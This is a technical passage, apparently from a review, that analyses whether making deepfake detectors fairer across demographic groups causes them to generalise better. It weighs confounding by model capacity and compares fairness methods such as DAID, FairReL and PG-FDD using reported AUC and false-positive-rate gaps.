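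*FairForensics* compares "accurate" and "inaccurate" versions of the descriptions that its detector learns from. The accurate ones describe a face as having "a white skin tone" or "diverse skin tones", and the inaccurate ones describe it as being "of a white race" or "a non-white race". This comparison doesn't show how mislabelling affects the detector, because only the wording changes, not which faces get which label. A proper test would change a known share of the labels at random, retrain the detector and measure the effect.

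The experiment still provides weak evidence against a strong link between fairness and generalisation. It tested two detectors, *FairForensics*' own and MFCLIP, on FF++, Celeb-DF and DFDC. In all six comparisons, the FPR gap was 2.8 to 6.0 points larger with the "inaccurate" wording. AUC never changed by more than 0.7 points, and in one case it rose. Fairness therefore changed a lot while generalisation barely changed, even though the training images were the same. The evidence is weak because AUC was between 50% (chance) and 63% throughout, so it had little room to fall.

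## Model capacity as a confounder

Cheng and colleagues estimate that fairness raises AUC by 2.35 points. Capacity, the other confounder in their graph, can't have distorted this estimate, because they trained a fairer and a less fair detector on each architecture. It could still distort comparisons among published detectors, although the evidence suggests that a network's design and earlier training matter more than its size. Capacity might also change how much a fairness method helps.

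### How size could affect both

A larger network has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The extra parameters could let it learn patterns found only in a rare group without losing accuracy on common groups, which would narrow the accuracy gap between groups and help on new data. But they could also let it memorise the rare group's training images.

Suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 training images of faces, and a genuine sign gives the right label for 85% of images of every kind. A network large enough to fit every image can use either one and memorise the exceptions. Using the shortcut requires less memorising, because it leaves 50 exceptions rather than 150. The memorised images don't help on new data, so a network that uses the shortcut fails on faces that don't fit it.

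A small network can't memorise the exceptions, so reweighting can change what it learns. If the 50 exceptions together count as much as the other 950 images, the shortcut is wrong on half of the total weight and the genuine sign is wrong on only 15%, so the small network does better with the genuine sign. Reweighting doesn't change how many images the large network has to memorise, so the shortcut still requires less memorisation.

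### Experiments on size and the worst-off group

The most direct experiments are from 2020 to 2022, and most used networks that are small by current standards. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed the memorisation argument and tested it on the CelebA blond-hair task and Waterbirds. Blond men make up under 1% of the CelebA training photos. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which usually match the species.

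Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gave rare groups more weight, as Cheng and colleagues did, and varied only the size of the network. On CelebA, the narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% in its worst-off group. In networks wide enough to fit all the training photos, that rate exceeded 60%, even though average error fell. Without reweighting, the worst-off group did badly at every size.

Discarding images from the common groups had the opposite effect. In the example above, keeping only 50 of the 950 images that fit the shortcut would leave 50 exceptions to the shortcut but only about 15 exceptions to the genuine sign. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the photos, with equal numbers from each group, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%.

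Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training in more detail in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, some starting from random weights and others pretrained on a large general dataset. Larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst-off group, and they did better only in some pretrained cases.

| Study | Training | Dataset | Worst-group error in larger networks |
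|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighted | CelebA | Rises from 25.6% to over 60% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighted | Waterbirds | Rises from 26.6% to at least 42.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Equal numbers per group | CelebA | Falls, reaching 15.1% |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary, pretrained | Waterbirds | Falls by about 18% |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary, pretrained | CelebA | Little change |
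| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary, random start | Both | Little change |

Under ordinary training, then, model size alone had little effect on the worst-off group, possibly because ordinary training rewards shortcuts at any size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in one type of regression, relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on data like the training data.

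The reweighting results matter more here because Cheng and colleagues used reweighting as their treatment. Sagawa and colleagues showed that reweighting does not change the final classifier in the extreme case where a linear model has enough features and trains to the limit without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

Deepfake detectors are probably a less extreme case. Cheng and colleagues regularised theirs with weight decay, and earlier work cited by Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting helps large networks when regularisation is strong. Size also did harm only when group and label were strongly correlated. In simulations with equal-sized groups, or with the shortcut removed, larger models did better even on the worst-off group. If demographic group barely predicts which FF++ images are fake, a larger detector is unlikely to do worse on rare groups.

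### Shrinking a trained network

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) reduced capacity by pruning, which removes a network's least important weights during training. They trained 30 networks on the blond-hair task at each level of pruning, so random differences between runs should have little effect on the averages. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. They concluded that compression amplifies bias.

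Those are relative increases from different starting points. Converting them to percentage points gives a different picture:

| | Full network | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, men | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| False positive rate, women | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Gap in false positive rate | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |
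| Gap in missed cases | 43.6 points | 41.1 points |

Both gaps shrank slightly because the pruned network got worse for everyone and lost more accuracy where the full network had done better. This is a mild case of levelling down. Comparing these two networks would suggest that greater fairness reduces accuracy, when pruning caused both changes. Cheng and colleagues worry about this kind of confounding, but here it occurs on photos like the training photos.

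Training time could confound comparisons in the opposite direction. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that longer training made CelebA networks both more accurate and less biased. If one team trains a large network for longer than another team trains a small one, comparing the two measures the effect of the extra training as well as the effect of size.

### Design without size

The best evidence that architecture can affect both fairness and generalisation comes from face recognition, where a network must find other photos of the same person. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 architectures with various settings, in 355 runs. To measure unfairness, they counted, for each photo, how many photos of other people the network placed closer to it than a photo of the same person, then compared the average counts for men and women.

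Among reasonably accurate networks, error and unfairness were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, a larger face dataset). So choosing the most accurate architecture is not a reliable way to get the fairest one.

Dooley and colleagues then searched automatically for architectures that were both accurate and fair. They started from a standard family called DPN and changed its basic operations, the loss and other training settings. On VGGFace2, the network they found had about the same error as a standard DPN (3.7% against 3.6%) and a slightly smaller gender gap (0.23 against 0.27). On six unfamiliar datasets, it was 3.3 to 8.5 points more accurate than the best standard network they tested. It was also fairer by race and age, although the search had considered only gender.

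This looks like the confounding path F ← architecture → A, where the confounder is the network's design rather than its size, but it would also fit a causal effect of fairness. A simple classifier could guess a person's gender from the new network's final features 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for standard DPNs. Perhaps the network generalised better because it relied less on gender. The search selected for accuracy and fairness together, so it can't show whether one led to the other.

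### Xception and EfficientNet

Xception probably has more parameters than EfficientNet, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as the lower-capacity architecture of the two. *Xception* (2016) reports 22.9 million parameters. About 2 million of those are in a final layer that sorts photos into 1,000 classes, so a detector with only two classes has about 21 million.

Cheng and colleagues do not specify in their main text which of the eight EfficientNet networks, B0 to B7, they used. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) lists 5.3 million parameters for B0 and 9.2 million for B2. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) lists 19 million for B4, 30 million for B5 and 66 million for B7. Only B5 and above therefore have more parameters than Xception. B4, the version that Ezeakunne and colleagues tested, has slightly fewer parameters than Xception and, by Tan and Le's figures, needs only about half as many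 calculations per image.

Parameter count is an imperfect measure of capacity because some designs use their parameters better. Xception outperformed an earlier network of almost the same size, and its designers attributed this to more efficient use of parameters rather than added capacity. B2 has less than half as many parameters as Xception but is slightly more accurate at classifying everyday photographs.

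Cheng and colleagues support their description of EfficientNet as the higher-capacity network by noting that it is known for stronger performance across datasets. But performance across datasets is the outcome they want to explain. If researchers call whichever network generalises better the higher-capacity one, capacity will predict generalisation by definition.

The mislabelling doesn't bias the 2.35-point estimate, but it means Cheng and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence about capacity itself. Without a fairness method, EfficientNet was fairer than Xception and mostly generalised better. If the experiment used the B4 version, EfficientNet was also the smaller network.

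### Pretraining and foundation models

Many recent detectors start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a very broad dataset. The usual choice is CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. CLIP has a different design from Xception, has many more parameters, and was trained on far more varied images. In 2026, Lu and colleagues trained detectors based on each model without any fairness method. Each cell of the table gives the figure for Xception first.

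| Test dataset | AUC (%) | Summed FPR gap (points) | Maximum equalised-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ (training dataset) | 88.5 → 92.4 | 16.8 → 15.9 | 12.1 → 11.4 |
| Celeb-DF | 70.9 → 74.4 | 25.4 → 23.3 | 16.8 → 15.7 |
| DFD | 76.7 → 81.1 | 29.2 → 31.5 | 18.1 → 20.7 |
| DFDC | 60.6 → 62.4 | 48.9 → 51.2 | 37.2 → 39.5 |

CLIP improved detection on every test dataset, but it was fairer only on FF++ and Celeb-DF. On DFD and DFDC, both fairness gaps grew. Switching to a foundation model can therefore produce a positive or negative association between fairness and generalisation, depending on the test dataset.

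Three other CLIP detectors in the same comparison, all designed for generalisation, had even higher AUCs. On DFDC, all three also had larger gaps than Xception on both measures. On DFD, their summed FPR gaps ranged from 19.4 to 27.4 points, so how researchers adapt CLIP can affect fairness more than whether they use it.

The number of trainable parameters may be a better measure of capacity here than the total number. FairReL, Lu and colleagues' own detector, keeps almost all of CLIP fixed. In each matrix it adapts, it trains only about 0.2% as many parameters as full training would. Lu and colleagues also trained a version in which every CLIP weight can change. The two versions, compared below, start from the same network and apply the same fairness losses to the same features.

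| Test dataset | AUC, all weights trained | AUC, small part trained | FPR gap, all weights trained (points) | FPR gap, small part trained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 79.1% | 79.7% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| DFD | 84.9% | 85.2% | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| DFDC | 64.8% | 65.7% | 40.5 | 41.2 |

Training a small part of the network gave a slightly higher AUC on all three datasets, but the summed FPR gap grew on two and shrank on one. Between training runs, FairReL's scores typically varied by up to 0.4 points in AUC and 0.6 points in the FPR gap, so most of these differences could be noise. A strong confounder would have to affect both fairness and generalisation, but a very large change in trainable capacity apparently had little effect on fairness and at most a small effect on generalisation.

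### Confounding and effect modification

An effect modifier changes how much difference a treatment makes, but it isn't necessarily a confounder. For example, a fertiliser may help crops more in dry soil than in wet soil. If a farmer treats half of every field, soil moisture can't confound the comparison, but the average benefit still depends on how much of the land is dry.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, architecture could modify the size of the gain but not confound it. An average gain of 2.35 points could be the equally weighted mean of 4 points with one architecture and 0.7 with the other. Someone building a detector on the second architecture should then expect a gain of 0.7 points. The average would also be a poor guide to the gain with a third architecture.

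Cheng and colleagues say instead that DAID removes capacity's confounding influence by aligning features across groups. Aligning features may well make a detector fairer, but it doesn't make a small network comparable with a large one. Comparing detectors of equal capacity removes the confounding, whether or not they use the alignment.

Dooley and colleagues' results show that the effect of a fairness method can depend strongly on architecture. On eight networks, they tested a method that deliberately mislabels some training photos of the group a network serves better. Error increased in all eight, while the gender gap narrowed in three and widened in five. The gap fell from 2.18 to 0.03 in one of the architectures they had found by search, but rose from 2.27 to 5.46 in a closely related one.

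### DAID's gains on four architectures

Cheng and colleagues applied DAID to four detectors, which allows a rough test of whether its effect varies. Each cell gives the AUC gain in points, then the percentage fall in Skew.

| Detector | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | +4.32, 22% | +1.85, 29% | +2.73, 20% |
| EfficientNet | +3.13, 19% | +1.19, 25% | +2.94, 16% |
| F³-Net | +2.18, 3% | +0.85, 63% | +2.51, 28% |
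| CADDM | +2.64, 26% | +2.56, 52% | +3.08, 33% |

All twelve changes are in the direction Cheng and colleagues predicted, so DAID's benefit on these datasets does not depend on a single architecture. The gains on DFDC are also nearly equal, differing by at most 0.6 points.

The gains vary more on Celeb-DF, where Xception gained about twice as much as F³-Net, a difference of 2.1 points. Comparing two gains involves four training runs. If AUC has a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs, as FairReL's did on Celeb-DF, the difference between two gains would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The observed difference is about 2.7 times that, so it is probably not just chance. But it is the largest of several possible comparisons, and these detectors may vary more between runs than FairReL does.

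There is no sign that size explains the variation. Xception gained more than EfficientNet on two datasets and slightly less on the third. The four detectors also differ in design, so even a clear pattern would not isolate the effect of capacity. A better test would be to widen a single network in steps, as Sagawa and colleagues did, and train it with and without the fairness method at each width.

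F³-Net's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that fairness itself produces the gains. On DFD, its Skew fell by 63%, the largest fall in the table, but its AUC rose by only 0.85 points, the smallest gain. On Celeb-DF, its Skew hardly changed, yet its AUC rose by 2.18 points. If lower Skew improved generalisation at a roughly constant rate, AUC should have risen much more on DFD than on Celeb-DF. Either the effect of fairness varies greatly between datasets or DAID improves detection partly by other means.

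In Brown and Russell's later test, DAID made Xception fairer by their measure but widened the gap in the much smaller MobileNetV3-Small, which suggests that whether the method works at all can depend on architecture. Sagawa and colleagues' memorisation argument would instead predict that reweighting helps the small network more. But the result is weak evidence against their argument, because DAID does more than reweight and the small network could barely tell real from fake on unfamiliar forgeries.

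## Different ways of making a classifier fairer and their effects on generalisation

Researchers can shrink a detector's group gap only by changing something else, such as the training data, the loss, the network's features or the decision threshold. If two of these changes make a detector equally fair but only one helps it on new data, fairness has no single effect on generalisation. Experiments that apply several fairness methods to the same network suggest that the effect does vary with the method.

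### Treatments with more than one version

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem in the many studies that estimate how much obesity shortens people's lives. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that these studies don't specify how anyone's body mass index (BMI) would change. A person might reach the same BMI by dieting or by exercising, and their risk of death could depend on which they did. The effect of having that BMI would then be ambiguous.

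A gap between groups summarises two quantities, so different pairs of values can give the same gap. False positive rates of 5% and 15% give a gap of 10 percentage points, but so do rates of 40% and 50%. BMI is a similar summary. *Composite variable bias* explains that many combinations of height and weight give the same BMI, which can bias estimates of cause and effect.

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, worked out what researchers can still estimate when a treatment has more than one version. In one of their examples, the result of surgery may depend on the surgeon. They write the outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is its version, such as surgery by surgeon 2. If every version gives the same outcome, researchers can ignore k. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* similarly says that versions may differ, as long as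 the differences don't meaningfully change the effect.

If the versions of a treatment have different effects, researchers can study each one separately or average over them. The average is useful to a patient who can't choose a surgeon, but it would change if different surgeons did the operations. VanderWeele and Hernán also discuss treatments that researchers create by splitting a variable into two levels. Cheng and colleagues did this when they used Skew to divide detectors into "low fairness" and "high fairness", so each training method that leads to high fairness is a version of the treatment.

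### Pearl's reply

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) defended the idea that obesity has an effect of its own. In his notation, do(obesity = x) means a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else alone, including diet and exercise. If dieting affects health in other ways, those are side effects of dieting, not part of the effect of obesity.

He compares this to tyre pressure. We can change the pressure only by changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to say that pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. Such effects are also useful to know. If we knew that smoking had no effect on cancer, we would also know that neither cigarette taxes nor school programmes against smoking could reduce cancer rates.

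By this reasoning, conflicting results from different fairness methods wouldn't rule out a single effect of fairness. Each result would combine that effect with the side effects of the method. (Cheng and colleagues cite Pearl's essay as a general reference on causal methods, but they don't discuss this problem.)

Pearl's defence works less well for a group gap than for tyre pressure, though. Tyre pressure affects how a wheel behaves, but nothing in a finished detector depends on its group gap. Researchers calculate both the gap and the AUC from the detector's scores. To change the gap at a fixed threshold, they have to change the scores, and many changes, none of them obviously minimal, would produce the same gap but different AUCs.

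Reliance on demographic cues would be a better candidate for the cause, because it is a property of the network itself and affects the network's output. According to the shortcut argument, this reliance both widens the gap and harms performance on new data. The gap would then be a symptom of the reliance, but not a very reliable one, since Jung and colleagues found that the gap can grow while a classifier relies less on direct signs of sex.

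### How DAID works

Cheng and colleagues combined several changes to training in DAID, and they tested some of them separately. The method has four parts:

1. DAID gives more weight to images from rare groups, using the inverse-frequency weights described earlier.
2. A detector turns each image into a list of numbers called features, h. DAID normalises them within each demographic group g, so that ĥ = (h − μ_g) / √(σ_g² + ε). Here μ_g and σ_g² are the group's mean and variance for each feature, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
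3. For pairs of images with the same label but from different groups, DAID adds an alignment loss, which is the average of 1 − cos(ĥ₁, ĥ₂) plus a small constant. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss therefore makes fakes from different groups look alike to the classifier, and does the same for real images.
4. A matrix U reduces the features to fewer dimensions, h̃ = Uᵀĥ. An orthogonality loss, ‖UUᵀ − I‖², keeps these dimensions from duplicating one another. It is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of UUᵀ and those of the identity matrix I.

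The total loss is

weighted classification loss + 0.7 × alignment loss + 0.2 × orthogonality loss.

The orthogonality loss is included because a network could satisfy the alignment loss by giving every image almost the same features. If U reduces d features to r, the orthogonality loss can't fall below d − r. It reaches that minimum exactly when the r directions are at right angles to one another and have length 1, so U can't map all the features onto one direction.

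The normalisation may have a weakness because it pools each group's real and fake images. Suppose a feature is 1 for every fake and 0 for every real image. In a group with 50% fakes, normalising turns these values into +1 and −1. In a group with 90% fakes, they become +0.33 and −3, so the same evidence of forgery gets a lower value in a group where fakes are common. This shouldn't matter much if every group in the training data has a similar share of fakes.

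DAID adds little to training time. With EfficientNet, training took 243 minutes instead of 233. The method needs demographic labels, which Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation.

### DAID's results, part by part

Cheng and colleagues compared a version of DAID built on CADDM with other detectors. Its AUC was higher than the best competitor's by 1.0 point on DFDC, 1.1 on DFD and 1.7 on Celeb-DF. Much of this lead comes from CADDM, which was already one of the stronger detectors. DAID applied to Xception had an AUC of 75.2% on Celeb-DF, 6.5 points below CADDM without any fairness method.

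They chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.2 after testing how different values affected generalisation. If they used the three test datasets for this, the results slightly overstate how well the method generalises. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing FairReL's settings on FF++ alone.

The next table shows what happened when Cheng and colleagues added parts of DAID to CADDM. Each cell gives Skew, then AUC.

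| Parts of DAID used | DFDC | DFD | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.183, 63.8% | 0.547, 88.6% | 0.391, 81.8% |
| Reweighting | 1.719, 64.9% | 0.295, 89.6% | 0.340, 83.1% |
| Reweighting and normalisation | 1.574, 66.0% | 0.274, 90.7% | 0.319, 84.0% |
| Alignment | 1.750, 65.4% | 0.273, 89.4% | 0.327, 83.6% |
| Alignment and orthogonality | 1.715, 65.0% | 0.271, 89.6% | 0.321, 83.9% |
| All except orthogonality | 1.495, 66.5% | 0.266, 91.1% | 0.292, 84.1% |
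| All | 1.460, 66.9% | 0.263, 91.2% | 0.289, 84.4% |

Reweighting and alignment each improved both measures on every dataset when used alone. They are quite different changes, so this is some of the best evidence for Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis. The one exception to this pattern is that adding the orthogonality loss to alignment slightly lowered AUC on DFDC.

The table also lets us test whether equally fair classifiers generalise equally well. On DFD, alignment alone and reweighting with normalisation had almost the same Skew (0.273 and 0.274), but their AUCs were 89.4% and 90.7%. If AUC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as FairReL's did on DFD, this 1.3-point difference is about three times what we would expect from chance. But CADDM's AUC may vary more than FairReL's, so this one comparison isn't decisive.

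The gains aren't proportional to the change in fairness either. On DFD, reweighting lowered Skew by 0.252 and raised AUC by 1.0 point. Adding normalisation lowered Skew by only another 0.021 but raised AUC by another 1.0 point.

DAID's combined gains in this table are smaller than the sum of the individual improvements, although Cheng and colleagues describe them as synergistic, meaning greater than the sum. On Celeb-DF, reweighting with normalisation raised AUC by 2.2 points and alignment with orthogonality raised it by 2.1, but using all four raised it by only 2.6. This overlap may support their hypothesis, because we would expect it if both pairs of changes worked partly by making the detector fairer. It would also occur if both taught the detector the same things about forgery.

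### Several methods on one network

Lu and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They started from Effort, a detector based on CLIP, and added different fairness methods to it:

- A prediction-level loss penalises differences between groups in the detector's output.
- Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to guess the person's group from the features, and trains the detector's features to make those guesses fail.
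- Full-feature alignment brings the groups' average features closer together.
- FairReL, their own method, adds two more targeted penalties.

One of FairReL's penalties splits the network's map of the image into seven bands, from coarse patterns to fine detail. For each band it computes D = Σ(E_g − Ē)², where E_g is the strength of the signal in group g and Ē is the average over groups. Bands with a larger D get more weight. On DFDC, Lu and colleagues found that groups differed most in the coarse bands, while real and fake images differed more in the finer ones. This supports their argument that demographic features and signs of forgery are partly separable.

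The other penalty aligns group averages in the small part of the network that changes during training. It is

Σ ‖μ_{y,g} − μ_y‖²,

where μ_{y,g} is the average feature list for group g among images with label y, μ_y is the average of these over groups, and the sum covers both labels and all groups. Lu and colleagues also tried a version of FairReL without this separation by label, which aligns real and fake images together.

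In the table below, each cell gives the AUC, then the summed FPR gap in points.

| Method added to Effort | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5%, 19.6 | 84.2%, 19.4 | 65.1%, 52.0 |
| Prediction-level loss | 78.4%, 18.9 | 84.1%, 18.6 | 64.9%, 50.8 |
| Adversarial removal | 77.9%, 18.2 | 83.6%, 18.1 | 64.2%, 49.7 |
| Full-feature alignment | 78.8%, 18.0 | 84.4%, 17.8 | 66.0%, 49.2 |
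| FairReL without separation by label | 77.3%, 11.6 | 83.0%, 14.4 | 62.5%, 40.1 |
| FairReL | 80.6%, 10.1 | 86.1%, 13.6 | 66.3%, 38.4 |

Every method made the detector fairer on all three datasets, but only FairReL and full-feature alignment also raised AUC on all three. The other three methods lowered AUC on every dataset, though the losses from the prediction-level method are small enough to be noise.

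Adversarial removal and full-feature alignment are the most informative pair to compare because they made the detector almost equally fair. On DFDC their gaps were 49.7 and 49.2 points, but their AUCs differed by 1.8 points, with one below the starting detector's AUC and the other above it. Lu and colleagues averaged each result over three training runs. If these methods vary as much between runs as FairReL does, the AUC difference is more than five times its standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

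The version without separation by label shows how a method can gain fairness by discarding evidence. Suppose a feature averages r for real images and f for fakes, in both groups. If the shares of fakes in groups A and B are p_A and p_B, the group averages differ by

(p_B − p_A)(f − r).

When the shares differ, making this zero without treating the groups differently requires f to equal r, but then the feature no longer separates real from fake. This can happen even if the shares are equal in the whole dataset. Lu and colleagues drew about 10 to 12 images per group in each training batch, so if half the images are fake, the share of fakes in a group would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and the penalty would keep pushing f and r together.

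Averaging over the methods doesn't give a useful answer either, because the average depends on which methods we include, as it did with the surgeons. On Celeb-DF, the five methods raised AUC by an average of 0.1 points, but without FairReL, the other four lowered it by an average of 0.4 points.

Fairer versions of this detector still show some tendency to generalise better. Lu and colleagues tested three other versions of FairReL, bringing the total to nine detectors, including plain Effort. The rank correlation between the FPR gap and AUC is −0.47 on Celeb-DF, −0.47 on DFD and −0.37 on DFDC, where a negative correlation means that detectors with smaller gaps tend to generalise better. None of these correlations is statistically significant. On Celeb-DF, leaving out the version without separation by label strengthens the correlation to −0.90, so one badly designed penalty accounts for much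 of the weakness.

Lu and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than to tune the alternatives, and FairReL's balanced batches may also have given it an advantage. But neither explains why the alternatives differ from one another.

### Conflicting results for the same method

Even when papers test the same fairness method, they disagree about its effect on generalisation. Cheng and colleagues found that PG-FDD had a lower AUC than plain Xception on Celeb-DF, but Lu and colleagues found that it had a higher one. Ding and colleagues also found an improvement in the same comparison, from 69.2% to 74.2%.

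The table shows the change in AUC, in points, relative to each team's own plain Xception. It includes DAW-FDD, the method Ju and colleagues designed to protect the worst-off groups.

| Method and team | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-FDD, Cheng and colleagues | −2.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| PG-FDD, Lu and colleagues | +4.5 | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| PG-FDD, Ding and colleagues | +5.1 | +6.4 | +3.5 |
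| DAW-FDD, Cheng and colleagues | −1.4 | −9.3 | −0.7 |
| DAW-FDD, Lu and colleagues | −0.5 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| DAW-FDD, Ding and colleagues | +4.9 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

In all 18 comparisons, the fairness method reduced the gap between the six groups, measured by Skew or by the summed FPR gap. AUC rose in eight and fell in ten.

One possible reason is that some teams compared the methods with a weaker version of Xception. On FF++, plain Xception scored 97.9% for Cheng and colleagues, 92.7% for Ding and colleagues and 88.5% for Lu and colleagues, though their test images may have differed. Any extra loss term has more room to improve a poorly trained detector.

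This can't explain the conflict on Celeb-DF, however. Cheng and colleagues got almost the same result for plain Xception there as Lu and colleagues, but the two teams' results for PG-FDD differed by 7.1 points, far more than the usual variation between training runs. Both teams report the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and image size. If they used these settings for every detector, the difference must come from something else, such as the weights of PG-FDD's losses or the length of training.

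The results for PG-FDD are hard to interpret because it does more than reduce group gaps. As Brown and Russell describe it, PG-FDD separates demographic features from forgery features, and general signs of forgery from those specific to one forgery method. It then uses an optimiser that looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss. Either the separation or the optimiser could improve generalisation without making the detector fairer.

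In Brown and Russell's own test, for example, PG-FDD raised both networks' AUC on unseen Face2Face fakes but made only one of them fairer. Xception's AUC rose from 58.1% to 60.5%, but its combined gap in error rates grew from 58.3 to 142.9 points. MobileNetV3-Small's AUC rose from 52.4% to 56.4%, and its gap shrank from 107.4 to 69.9 points. These AUCs are close to chance, so we shouldn't read much into the sizes of the changes.

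### Changing the decisions without retraining

Another way to make a detector fairer is to leave it alone and change how its scores become decisions. Brown and Russell tested three methods of this kind, known as post-processing:

- FF-Max gives each demographic group its own threshold. It chooses the thresholds that give the worst-off group the highest accuracy on held-out images.
- FF-Discover does the same for clusters of similar-looking faces, so it needs no demographic labels.
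- FFT trains a small network to produce a new score from the old score and a numerical description of the face.

FF-Max and FF-Discover can't change the AUC of the original scores, because they don't change the scores. They can still change fairness. On the unseen Face2Face fakes, FF-Discover raised MobileNetV3-Small's accuracy in the worst-off group from 27.8% to 40.2%, and the combined gap fell from 107.4 to 97.1 points. For this intervention, the effect of greater fairness on AUC is exactly zero. (Subtracting each cluster's threshold from its scores would give the same decisions but could change the pooled AUC by arithmetic alone.)

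New thresholds affect accuracy because they change which images count as fake. With FF-Discover, overall accuracy on the same fakes fell from 47.8% to 45.1% for MobileNetV3-Small but rose from 41.4% to 53.2% for Xception.

Post-processing doesn't always close the gap, either. On OpenForensics, FF-Max increased Xception's combined gap from 20.7 to 60.8 points. FF-Max sets thresholds for high accuracy in the worst-off group, but two groups can have the same accuracy while one has more false alarms and the other more missed fakes. It also lowered the worst-off group's accuracy on the test images from 92.9% to 87.0%, so the thresholds had not carried over well from the held-out images.

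FFT changes the scores, so it can change AUC. On the unseen fakes, AUC rose by 1.7 points for Xception and 2.5 for MobileNetV3-Small. The combined gap widened from 58.3 to 96.4 points for Xception but narrowed from 107.4 to 86.6 for MobileNetV3-Small. FFT learns from real and fake labels and uses extra information about the face, so its AUC gains may have nothing to do with fairness.

Adding FFT to detectors that already used a fairness method made their accuracy on unseen fakes better but their AUC worse. With Xception, AUC fell by 5.5 to 11.2 points across the four methods tested, while accuracy rose by 11.7 to 23.8 points. For DAID, AUC fell from 62.1% to 50.9% and accuracy rose from 40.7% to 63.7%. Since that AUC is close to chance, the extra accuracy may come mostly from choosing the more common label more often.

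### A rival causal graph

Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis treats fairness as a step between training and generalisation:

training method → fairness → generalisation

A rival graph makes the training method a common cause:

fairness ← training method → generalisation

In the rival graph, a training method can improve both fairness and generalisation, but making the detector fairer in some other way might not help it generalise. VanderWeele and Hernán similarly draw no direct arrow from surgery to survival in their diagram, because knowing which surgeon operated already tells us that there was an operation. If we know exactly how someone trained a detector, the label "high fairness" also adds little information.

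The seven versions of CADDM fit Cheng and colleagues' graph fairly well, since the fairer versions mostly had higher AUCs. FairReL also fits it, because it had the smallest gaps and the highest AUCs in Lu and colleagues' comparison of methods. But these results are also consistent with the rival graph, because both teams designed their methods to improve fairness and generalisation together.

Several other results are hard to explain with Cheng and colleagues' graph alone. If training affected generalisation only through fairness, adversarial removal and full-feature alignment should have produced similar AUCs, since they made the same network almost equally fair. FairReL without separation by label should have generalised better than plain Effort, but it did worse on all three datasets. A curved relationship between fairness and AUC can't explain why detectors with the same fairness have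 different AUCs.

Ding and colleagues' experiments provide further evidence for the rival graph. Part of their method brings the distribution of scores in each group closer to the overall distribution, separately for real and fake images. They tested this part on its own:

| Network and dataset | Summed FPR gap (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Xception, Celeb-DF | 27.4 → 27.1 | 69.2% → 72.9% |
| Xception, DFD | 35.1 → 32.3 | 74.3% → 77.8% |
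| Xception, DFDC | 53.4 → 46.3 | 56.1% → 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, Celeb-DF | 24.8 → 21.3 | 71.7% → 72.4% |
| ResNet-50, DFD | 33.5 → 26.1 | 71.3% → 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, DFDC | 48.1 → 45.5 | 57.8% → 60.6% |

With Xception on Celeb-DF, AUC rose by 3.7 points but the gap hardly changed. With ResNet-50 (another standard network) on DFD, the gap shrank by 7.3 points but AUC fell slightly. The other part of the method removes the 2% of the last layer's channels that best distinguish demographic groups. Adding this step improved both measures in all six cases. On Celeb-DF, it cut ResNet-50's gap from 21.3 to 5.6 points and raised AUC by 5.0 points. If the shortcut argument is right, we would expect a change aimed directly at demographic features to improve both measures in this way.

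A method that doesn't use demographic labels can also improve both fairness and generalisation. DAG-FDD, a simpler relative of DAW-FDD, trains the detector on the hardest images by minimising the average of the largest losses. For example, if four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the method counts the worst half, the average is 1.15. In Ding and colleagues' tests with Xception, DAG-FDD reduced the summed FPR gap on all three unfamiliar datasets and raised AUC by 2.0 to 3.1 points. Focusing on hard images could plausibly help rare groups and also help the detector learn more about forgery, which would make it a common cause of better fairness and better generalisation.

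Both graphs could be partly right. For any one method, we could write

change in AUC = β × reduction in the gap + other effects of the method,

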